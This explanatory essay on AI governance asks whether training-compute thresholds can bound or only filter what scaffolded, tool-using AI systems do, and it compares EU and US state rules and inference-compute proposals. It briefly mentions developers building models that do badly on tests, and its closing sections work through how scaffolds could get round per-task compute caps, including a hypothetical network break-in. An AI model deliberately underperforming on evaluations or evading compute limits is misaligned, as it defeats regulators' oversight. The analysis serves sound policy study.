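# Scaffolds, tools and agent orchestration: can compute limits bound what a deployed AI system can do?

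## What surrounds a model in a deployed system, and what compute metrics count

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, mostly by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Training the most capable models takes so much arithmetic that few companies can pay for it. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total the model's training compute. Since 2023 some governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or notifying a regulator.

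People rarely use a model by itself. On its own, a model cannot open a file, search the web or look up what a user asked last week. The software that does these things for it is called the scaffold, though much of the industry says "harness". A deployed system consists of a model, its scaffold, its tools, the data it can reach and the budget for running it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an influential defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a similar distinction, defining the model as the weights and source code and the system as everything beyond them. They add that no common distinction exists and that regulators need to supply one.

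The same weights can do quite different things in different scaffolds, and anyone with access to a model can improve a scaffold without training anything. A limit on compute therefore limits danger only to the extent that compute tracks what the finished system can do.

### How a model becomes an agent

An agent is a model running in a loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, most built for programming, uses the formula "agent = model + harness". Suppose a teacher has a program that averages a list of exam marks and crashes when the list is empty. She opens a coding agent and types, "Fix the crash when there are no marks."

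The scaffold first assembles the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lists what goes in before the user's message: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user or the project has stored, and the current folder and command shell. The teacher's eight words come after several pages of text that she never sees.

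The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text naming an operation and its arguments. Here it outputs a request to print the file that contains the averaging code. The request is only text, and the model cannot carry it out itself.

Before running the command, the scaffold may check it against a set of permissions. Codex, for example, has written rules that allow some commands, ask the user about others and forbid the rest. The scaffold then runs the command on the teacher's computer, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. The input now includes the code, and the model outputs an edit that handles the empty list. The scaffold applies the edit and returns a confirmation. The model then asks for a test run, and the scaffold runs the tests and sends back the results in the same way.

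*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model retains nothing between requests. An agent that needs twenty exchanges therefore sends its list of tools twenty times, along with a growing history. If the first input has P tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes) and each round adds r more, the model reads nP + r·n(n−1)/2 tokens over n rounds, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per round, the model reads 290,000 tokens over twenty rounds, though the last input has only 24,000. Providers reduce this computation by caching, which reuses earlier work when a new input begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Bolin reports that when caching works, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with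 the conversation, but that even listing the tools in a different order destroys the benefit.

Every model also has a maximum length for input and output combined, which caching does not extend. Repairing an averaging function will not come near this limit, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on one request can reach it. Most scaffolds respond with compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. In the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Anthropic's Claude Code compacts when the history comes within about 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, while Google's Gemini CLI does so once the history passes half the limit and keeps the latest 30 per cent word for word. Because summaries lose information, Mistral's agent puts the user's earlier messages back in alongside the summary to preserve the original goal.

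The scaffold also needs a rule for ending the loop. Usually, when the model produces a message without a tool call, the scaffold shows it to the user and stops. Many scaffolds add limits on the number of rounds, the money spent or the time elapsed. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls in a row. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can reject a final answer and make the model continue if it has changed code without running a fresh check. Pi, another open-source agent, has no cap and runs for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. These rules largely determine how much computation a task may use.

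None of this needs much code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool, implements a working loop in roughly 100 lines of Python. Commercial products run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safety, user experience and extensibility, and little of it to completing the task.

### What developers add to the loop

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the techniques for improving a finished model into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and better data for further training. Only further training changes the weights, and some tool techniques also use it to teach a model a new tool. The other techniques change what goes into the model or what happens to its output. The field has since grown more elaborate, and it helps to separate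 six kinds of addition.

Prompting means changing the text that the model receives. The scaffold might include a few solved examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or an instruction to write a test that reproduces the teacher's crash before changing the code. Prompting requires no training, but longer inputs and longer chains of reasoning take more computation.

A tool is any outside program, service or machine that the model can call through the scaffold. Mini-SWE-Agent offers one tool, a command shell, while Claude Code offers 43. Alier Forment and colleagues distinguish two ways of providing tools. A scaffold can send a description of every operation with every request, or it can give the model a shell and rely on what the model learned in training about ordinary command-line programs. Either way, the tool runs on its own hardware. The teacher's tests, for example, run on an ordinary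 processor, and no count of the model's operations includes that work.

Retrieval is fetching stored text or data and adding it to the model's input. The agent finds the averaging function by searching the project's files for its name. The eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied rely on plain text search, file patterns and code parsers; none searches code by numerical similarity of meaning.

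Memory is stored text that carries over from one session to the next, such as a note that a project keeps its tests in an unusual folder. In Codex, a background process extracts facts from past sessions, and a second instance of the model tidies them up without asking for approval. Gemini CLI instead puts proposed entries in an inbox for the user to approve.

A model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so a scaffold can sample several answers and choose one. It could request ten different repairs, run the tests on each, and keep one that passes. Where no test exists, it can take a majority vote or have a second model score the candidates. The method is limited by how well the scaffold chooses. It also raises the running cost. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a scoring model rated 100 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, which multiplied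 the running cost by about 200.

Orchestration divides the work among several model instances and combines their results. One instance might look for other parts of the program that share the fault while another writes the repair and a third reviews it, each with its own history. In Claude Code and Codex, a coordinating instance can hand out such tasks. Omnigent, released by the software company Databricks in June 2026, coordinates complete scaffolds from eleven vendors.

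In practice these additions come bundled, and test results seldom separate their effects from the model's. Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that the score developers report for a model is usually a "model-plus-harness score".

### Three amounts of compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model's weights. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 processor running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of those processors running for a week.

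Building and tuning the scaffold also takes computation, and this part gets the least attention. Developers find out which instructions, tools and memory arrangements work by repeatedly running the finished model on test tasks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) illustrates how the work multiplies. Five components that can each be on or off give 2^5 = 32 combinations to test, and each further component doubles the number.

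A rough calculation shows how much compute it might take to tune a scaffold. In the experiments of Alier Forment and colleagues, an agent had to find a reported issue in a code repository, apply a supplied change, submit it for review and count some files. The median successful run used 81,510 input tokens. Trying 32 combinations on 100 tasks of that size, three times each, would take about 780 million tokens. Reading a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, so a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU threshold. This estimate leaves out the model's own output, which would raise it, and caching, which would lower it. An automated search through many thousands of designs could use far more compute, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in an analysis of agent test results, speculate that firms will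 spend increasing amounts of compute on optimising scaffolds. Published cost figures can mislead here. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the one-time cost of an enhancement is typically under 1 per cent of the cost of training, but they count only the compute for further training of the model, and leave out trial runs to tune a scaffold and the engineers' labour.

Running compute, which many authors call inference compute, is what the finished system uses when it works on tasks. By the same rule of thumb, one successful run of the repository task would take about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and some sixty million such runs would be needed to equal 10^25. The amount is therefore tiny or vast depending on whether one counts per task, per customer or over the life of the product. It also varies with the outcome, as the median failed run in the same experiments used 181,806 input tokens, more than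 twice as many as a successful one. A rule about running compute would have to specify what to count over before it could set a number, a problem that training compute does not have because a model has one training history.

Existing thresholds count the first of these amounts, though there is some disagreement about what it should include. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) as examples. Heim and Koessler would rather count only pre-training, the large initial run, because many different firms fine-tune the same model and because, they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent to the pre-training computation and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they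 knew of. Under the recital, if a developer runs a finished model to generate training data for the next one, that computation counts towards the new model's total. On the most natural reading of the text, running the same model for the same number of hours to find a better scaffold would not count towards any model's total, because it does not change the weights.

The total also excludes the compute used to run a model day to day. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the since-revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that none of them addresses it. Companies that build on other people's models are mostly outside the count as well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. A firm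 that writes a much better scaffold without changing the weights uses no training compute, so it stays below this threshold.

### Bounding and filtering

Whether these omissions matter depends on what the compute figure is used for. Let D be a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. A compute threshold bounds D if no system below the threshold can reach D with any available scaffold. It filters for D if most systems that reach D are above the threshold.

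The claim that a compute threshold bounds what systems can do is much stronger than the claim that it is a useful filter. Suppose twenty systems can do the dangerous thing and eighteen of them use models above the threshold. The threshold is a fairly good filter, but it is not a bound, because two of the systems use models below it and even one would be enough to disprove a bound. A filter can be useful even if it misses some cases. It can also catch harmless models, a drawback that Heim and Koessler accept when they call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk".

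A bound that must hold for "any scaffold available" is hard to establish by testing, because testers can try only a few of the scaffolds it covers. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software issues across five scaffolds, but the best single scaffold solved only 147 of them, and only 52 were solved in all five. Testing the model in one scaffold would therefore have underestimated what someone with all five could do with it. The set of available scaffolds also grows, so a model that is under a bound at release can exceed it a year later without further training, and if its weights are public they can't be recalled.

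*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) formalizes the assumption behind a compute bound. Suppose experience shows that every agent built with up to 10^24 FLOP of training compute is acceptable. To permit agents up to 10^25 FLOP on that basis, a regulator must assume that a modest increase in training compute keeps agents acceptable whatever data, architecture and algorithm are used. The paper considers this assumption reasonable for standard language models but weaker for agents that reason and plan, because they depend heavily on compute at run time. It also finds that the assumption fails when new techniques produce the same ability with much less training compute. A bound on deployed systems needs a stronger assumption, since it must hold across different scaffolds as well as different training configurations.

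Counting the compute used to run a model, as well as to train it, would close part of this gap. A rule could set a training threshold and cap the compute used on each task. But the scaffold could still change under the cap, and some scaffolds use a budget far more efficiently than others. In the strongest cases Gundlach and colleagues found, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. To bound what a system can do, the cap would have to be set against the most efficient scaffold anyone can build, including ones that do not exist yet.

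Whether a law needs its compute threshold to be a bound or only a filter depends on how it treats systems below the threshold. If developers may release those systems without further checks, the law in effect relies on the threshold as a bound. A filter is enough if the threshold only determines whom the regulator examines first and other rules cover the rest.

Most defenders of training thresholds want them only as a filter. Heim and Koessler, for example, would use a threshold to pick out models for testing and let the test results determine which safeguards apply. Others would also count the compute used to run a model, because they worry that developers can get around a training threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more running compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute, which would let a developer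 stay under a threshold and still deploy an equally capable system. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies a drawback of counting running compute, which is that the threshold then depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A third group would attach duties to measured dangerous capabilities and use compute at most to decide who gets tested and when. A fourth would place duties on the firms that develop and deploy AI, whatever the size of their models. This approach doesn't need compute to bound what a system can do, because firms can't avoid the rules by staying under a compute threshold.

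## The case for training compute as a first filter

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, so a regulator must choose which models to test. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best basis for this first selection because it is cheap to measure, available early and hard to fake. They say that measures that track danger more closely lack these qualities, though they do not claim that compute itself measures danger well.

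Training compute is informative because of scaling laws, the empirical relationship between a model's training compute and its loss (a score for how badly it predicts data). More compute lowers the loss along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can also do more harm, both through misuse and because more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually, and risk also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can cope. If scaling laws stopped holding, compute would lose its value as a filter, though Heim and Koessler expect any such change to be slow.

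Training compute is easy to estimate before a model exists, when capability tests are not yet possible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6PD for a dense language model, which uses all its weights on every token. C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A developer planning to train 600 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens can calculate that the run will take about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the main run starts and allows an error of 30 per cent. It asks for notice within two weeks once a developer knows that its model will cross the EU threshold.

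Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a large power supply. A company that rents out the chips can confirm how many operations a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. By contrast, confirming a capability score may require access to the model and staff who can repeat the tests, and Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators have such staff.

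They also think a compute threshold is hard to evade. For a given design and training method, a developer who uses less training compute gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to lower, because a developer can choose convenient tests or build a model that does badly on them. They regard better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as gradual progress in the field that calls for updating the threshold from time to time.

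Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to dismiss because it can pass on ability without repeating the compute that first produced it. New York's legislature originally covered models distilled from frontier models but later removed the provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Commission likewise lets developers leave out the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model when counting training compute.

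The last advantage is that a compute threshold places the burden of testing on firms that can probably afford it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out salaries and earlier experiments. A fixed threshold protects smaller firms less as compute gets cheaper. If the compute that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the rate they cite for machine-learning chips, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $1.9 million by 2028.

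Other regulators use a simple measure to decide where to look more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks the concentration of a contaminant before beginning a fuller ecological study. Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, could apply as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold and lapse if tests showed them unnecessary. Rules on discrimination, copyright and liability would not depend on compute.

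### What to count after pre-training

Heim and Koessler accept that work done after pre-training can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to the estimates they cite. They would still exclude the compute used for that work when applying a threshold. The scaling laws that justify a threshold relate performance to pre-training compute, and Heim and Koessler see no empirical basis for a threshold on the combined total. The extra compute is also usually small, though fine-tuning a small robotics model called Swift took about twice the compute of its pre-training. When many firms fine-tune the same model, a cumulative count would also require measuring, and possibly testing, every version again.

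A compute threshold can reasonably leave out training done after pre-training, as long as the amount stays small. If 1 per cent more compute can produce a gain worth a five-fold increase in training, counting that 1 per cent does not make the total a better guide to ability. But a developer who shifted much of its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) could stay under a threshold that counted only pre-training.

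Recital 111 of the AI Act closes that route by counting computation that enhances the model before deployment. The European Commission has since said that developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular all compute that directly updates the weights. They should also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score outputs, or research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

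That last exemption seems to fit most scaffold development, in which an engineer runs a finished model on test tasks, reads the results and writes better instructions. Automated search, in which software rewrites the scaffold and keeps whatever scores best, fits less well because no person has to learn anything. The general rule might be stretched to cover automated search, but it concerns the model's capabilities, and the scaffold is outside the model.

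### The reply to the scaffold objection

A better scaffold can therefore raise what a system does without adding to its training compute. Defenders of thresholds reply that a filter only selects models for testing, and that the tests then account for scaffolds. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to use fine-tuning and other enhancements to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible, and to repeat the tests periodically as enhanced versions appear. They would also base the threshold on finished products. A regulator should choose 10^25 operations because it thinks systems like ChatGPT need oversight, not because of what the bare model can do.

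This part of the reply is about the design of a law, so anyone can check it by reading the law. But it doesn't cover models below the compute threshold, which go untested in any scaffold, and for these the defenders need an empirical claim. Heim and Koessler make two such claims. They expect enhancements to improve incrementally, without letting a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. They also suggest, citing a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, that some enhancements work better on larger models, in which case new scaffolds would tend to widen the gap between strong and weak models.

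Both claims are about how models rank against each other. A regulator can use ranking to find the most capable current systems, but not to tell whether a model poses a particular danger. Breaking into a given company's network, for example, takes a certain level of skill, however capable the best model is. Even if scaffolds help strong models most, they could still raise a weaker model above that level.

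To guard against later enhancements, Heim and Koessler propose a safety buffer, with the threshold set perhaps ten times lower than present systems would justify. A regulator worried about today's systems trained with 10^26 FLOP or more would then set its threshold at 10^25. But if later scaffolds added the equivalent of a 20-fold increase in training compute, the top of the range cited for existing enhancements, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the worrying level while remaining below the threshold. How well a buffer works therefore depends on how accurately the regulator estimates future gains.

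### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

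The 10^25 figure is only a presumption, and exceptions are possible in either direction. A developer above the line may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, a standard that the European Commission expects to rise over time. Safeguards the developer has added don't count toward this argument, but the Commission does advise developers to describe the model's expected tool use. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. EU law can therefore cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but only if someone identifies the danger.

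In the United States, the 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and above 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Its definition referred to the computing power used in training and did not mention fine-tuning or other later work. The order is no longer in force, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, applies to models above that threshold, and New York copied California's definition almost word for word when it amended its RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the New York law takes effect.

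Both states count later training toward the compute total. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the total covers the original training run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A new scaffold is hard to count as any of these, since it leaves the model unchanged. New York also dropped an earlier condition that the compute must have cost more than $100 million, and both states now use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties.

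The two state definitions depend on compute alone, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is outside both laws, however capable a scaffold makes it. In assigning legal duties, California and New York therefore treat their threshold as a bound, which is more than Heim and Koessler's argument supports.

### How many models will cross each line

A filter must also pass a manageable number of models to the testers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions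 seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of the compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The medians below come from 1,000 runs of the simulation, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

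The intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but the forecasters had fitted the simulation to data from the same years, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would give. Their source was a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, some models in the table would not come under the EU's rules, because their developers will not offer them in Europe.

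Even the lower ends of the intervals imply a heavy load for the EU. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by itself. In April 2026 it had still not committed to doing so, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

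There are arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but also let more and smaller firms reach that ability, which is a reason to raise it. Growing evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it.

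One solution is to define the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. They add that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. Scaffolds make that choice harder. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or five-fold a year, a model the size of 2025's largest would fall far below the relative threshold by 2028. A developer could then release such a model with scaffolds that had three more years of development, and would have no duty to test it.

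## The case for counting running compute as well

Better scaffolds often improve results by using more compute on each task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more rounds of tool calls. A threshold on training compute does not count any of this. One response is to count running compute as well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, recommends that regulators monitor running compute along with data and advances in algorithms.

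### How running compute lifts a model over a threshold

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out the problem in 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Earlier studies had found that ten times more running compute on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb inside that range, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

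effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra running compute

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times its usual compute, the equivalent training exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, and Ord puts it at the level of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be ten times below the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model about a hundred times above it. The two ends of the range put its equivalent training compute at 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

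AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, shows how large the effect can be. When its final network chose moves without looking ahead, it had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the program searched ahead, using the same network thousands of times per move, its estimated rating was 5,185, far above the best human players. Unlike Go, many of the tasks language models work on have no clear measure of success. Ord expects extra running compute to help most where someone can check the answer, and on tasks that take people a long time. Finding a way into a computer network meets both conditions.

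A user can also concentrate running compute on a few problems, which nobody can do with training compute. Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Ten thousand times as many tokens for one question would be ten million, or about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is less than a millionth of the model's training compute, and would cost about $14 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed for training. The actual cost would be higher because chips usually run well below full capacity when serving a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, suggests that developers may not bother to evade thresholds this way because it makes each interaction more expensive. That is a reasonable argument for a product with millions of users, but it hardly applies to someone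 with a few valuable targets.

According to Ord, one technical limit is that many techniques for using more running compute stop helping beyond some point, and a GPT-4-class model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. But he thought developers were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

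Ord objects to simply adding running compute to the threshold because existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects. If the threshold also depended on use, the same model could go from below it to above it within a day. He considers a compromise that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also any model above a smaller figure, such as 10^24, that has had further training to make good use of long reasoning. This keeps the test on the model, but he concedes that it is more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also miss a model whose long reasoning comes mostly from its scaffold.

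### Three quantities a rule could limit

Compute per task is the number of operations a system uses on one assignment, from the user's request to the final result. Limiting it restricts how long the system can work on any single problem, so it is the closest of the possible measures to Ord's argument. However, it is difficult to decide where a task ends. Pistillo and Villalobos count compute per request, which is easy to log, but an agent makes many requests during one assignment. A scaffold can also save its notes and continue under a new request. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* points out that a different agent may later use such stored results, possibly without knowing that they came from an earlier run.

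A rule could instead cap the total compute that one customer or one deployed product uses over a day or a month, so that splitting an assignment into small requests would not get around it. Providers already set limits of this kind for commercial reasons. Ansari reports that Anthropic's published limits range from 30,000 input tokens a minute for the lowest paying tier to as many as 10 million for the highest. Even the lowest limit allows 43 million tokens a day, enough for about 500 successful runs of the code-repository task that Alier Forment and colleagues used. A limit low enough to hamper an attacker would stop much ordinary business, since a firm translating its product catalogue may well use more compute than one. Several customers can also work on the same problem, and as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* observes, when agents search at random, the chance that at least one finds a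 solution rises with their number.

Total running capacity is the number of operations per second that a firm's or a country's chips can perform. Limiting it restricts how many tasks can run at once. Ord notes that if developers raise running compute per task a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only 1 per cent as many tasks, so a dangerous ability that depends on heavy running compute will at first be scarce. But a capacity limit does little to stop someone from using a lot of compute on a single hard problem. The 2023 US executive order set reporting requirements for providers hosting clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The ten-million-token question above would take a fifth of a second of such a cluster's full output.

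### Adding the two amounts into one score

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose a measure that covers both kinds of compute. They take the logarithm of each, multiply it by a weight and add the results:

C = a log(training compute) + b log(running compute)

The measure uses logarithms because performance tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The paper calls the measure "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and gives no values for a and b.

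Suppose system A runs a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^12 FLOP per task, while system B runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 10^15 FLOP per task. With base-ten logarithms and a fixed at 1, the scores depend on b as follows.

| Weight on running compute (b) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| 0.7 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| 1.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 |

B has a hundredth of A's training compute and a thousand times its running compute, so the two tie when b, the weight on running compute, is two-thirds. A regulator would rank A as the more capable system if b were lower and B if it were higher. Ord cites estimates of b from 0.5 to 1, so either ranking is possible.

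Even with better measurement, no single weight would fit every task, because the exchange rate between running and training compute varies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a general exchange rate that implies a weight between two-thirds and 1 at first, and close to zero once the gains level off. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 10^5 to 10^6 times more running compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 10^3 to 10^4, which implies a weight between 0.5 and 0.8. A general-purpose system would therefore need a different score for each kind of work.

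The formula also counts model size twice. A larger model uses more operations for every token, so A's size raises its score in both the training term and the running term, although it may reason no longer than a small model would. Ord's rule avoids this by counting only running compute beyond the model's normal level. Pistillo and Villalobos put the normal level for a model trained with 10^24 at about 10^11 per request, which would make 10^12 about normal for A. Ord's rule then gives A a score of 26 and B a score of 26.8, a gap equivalent to six times more training compute, whereas the weighted sum gave them nearly equal scores.

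Pistillo and Villalobos would use the exchange rate without calculating a general score. They would count a model as crossing the training threshold once its extra running compute is worth enough training compute to make up the difference. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10^15 per request when 10^11 would be normal. They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model therefore counts as 10^26 and exceeds the EU threshold. The error matters little, because they estimate that general gains level off at about that point.

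The proposal becomes hard to administer for programming, the skill that matters most for attacks on computers. If running compute can substitute for a 10^3- to 10^4-fold increase in training compute, a regulator enforcing a threshold of 10^26 would have to monitor the use of models trained with as little as 10^22. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 at the end of 2024, and more above 10^22. For open-weight models, the regulator could not know how much running compute to count, because each user decides that privately.

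### What regulators could enforce today

Providers charge by the token, so they already do much of the necessary metering. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, reviews twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict the system, for example by filtering outputs or suspending an account. Ansari rated each from "currently deployable" to "speculative", relying mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon's service.

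Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms build on commercial technology already in production, including token accounting for each request and rate limits for each customer. Two more could be ready in two to three years, and two need five to ten years of research. The last, measuring the energy and cost of each request for regulatory purposes, is speculative. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. This second rating is a reasonable check on whether the technology exists, but "deployable" in this scheme means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology. Ansari assessed separately whether each mechanism would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

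That assessment considered developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of resources. It rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a state-level user. Against a state that deploys models itself, it rated 17 inadequate and three partially protective. Such a state can run a model in its own data centres, where no company meters tokens or closes accounts. Two of the partial ratings rest on cryptography that is hard to forge. The third, for rate limits, rests on the argument that a deployer must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems generous, since a state with enough chips of its own need not use one, and an attack on a few targets does not require commercial scale.

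Regulators would have to enforce a limit on total running capacity through the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari found that cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer uses, but each company's records cover only its own service and leave out privately owned machines. Nvidia's H100 chips count the operations they perform, but the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. According to an estimate Ansari cites, tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a regulator could limit the running compute of cooperative firms but would have to estimate everyone else's from signs such as power consumption.

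### Why a limit on work does not limit difficulty

Even perfect metering would measure only how much computing a system does, and a difficult task doesn't always need a lot of it. A token count reflects how many steps a system takes, but much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right ones. In the repository experiments, failed runs typically used more tokens than successful ones.

Suppose a rule caps each task at one million tokens. A system needs 100,000 tokens for one attempt to break into a network, each attempt independently succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the attacker can tell at once when one has worked. The cap allows ten attempts, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Someone writes a scaffold that halves the tokens per attempt to 50,000 and doubles the success rate to 10 per cent. Twenty attempts now fit under the same cap, and the chance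 rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The regulator would have to lower the cap to about 240,000 tokens to bring the chance back to 40 per cent. Researchers who ran the same model in different scaffolds have found cases where a scaffold got better results with fewer tokens.

A scaffold can also move work outside the capped period. It might use a lot of compute once to find a method, save the method as a page of instructions, and give that page to the model at the start of every later task. Each later task would then use little compute, even if it would have been very hard without the instructions.

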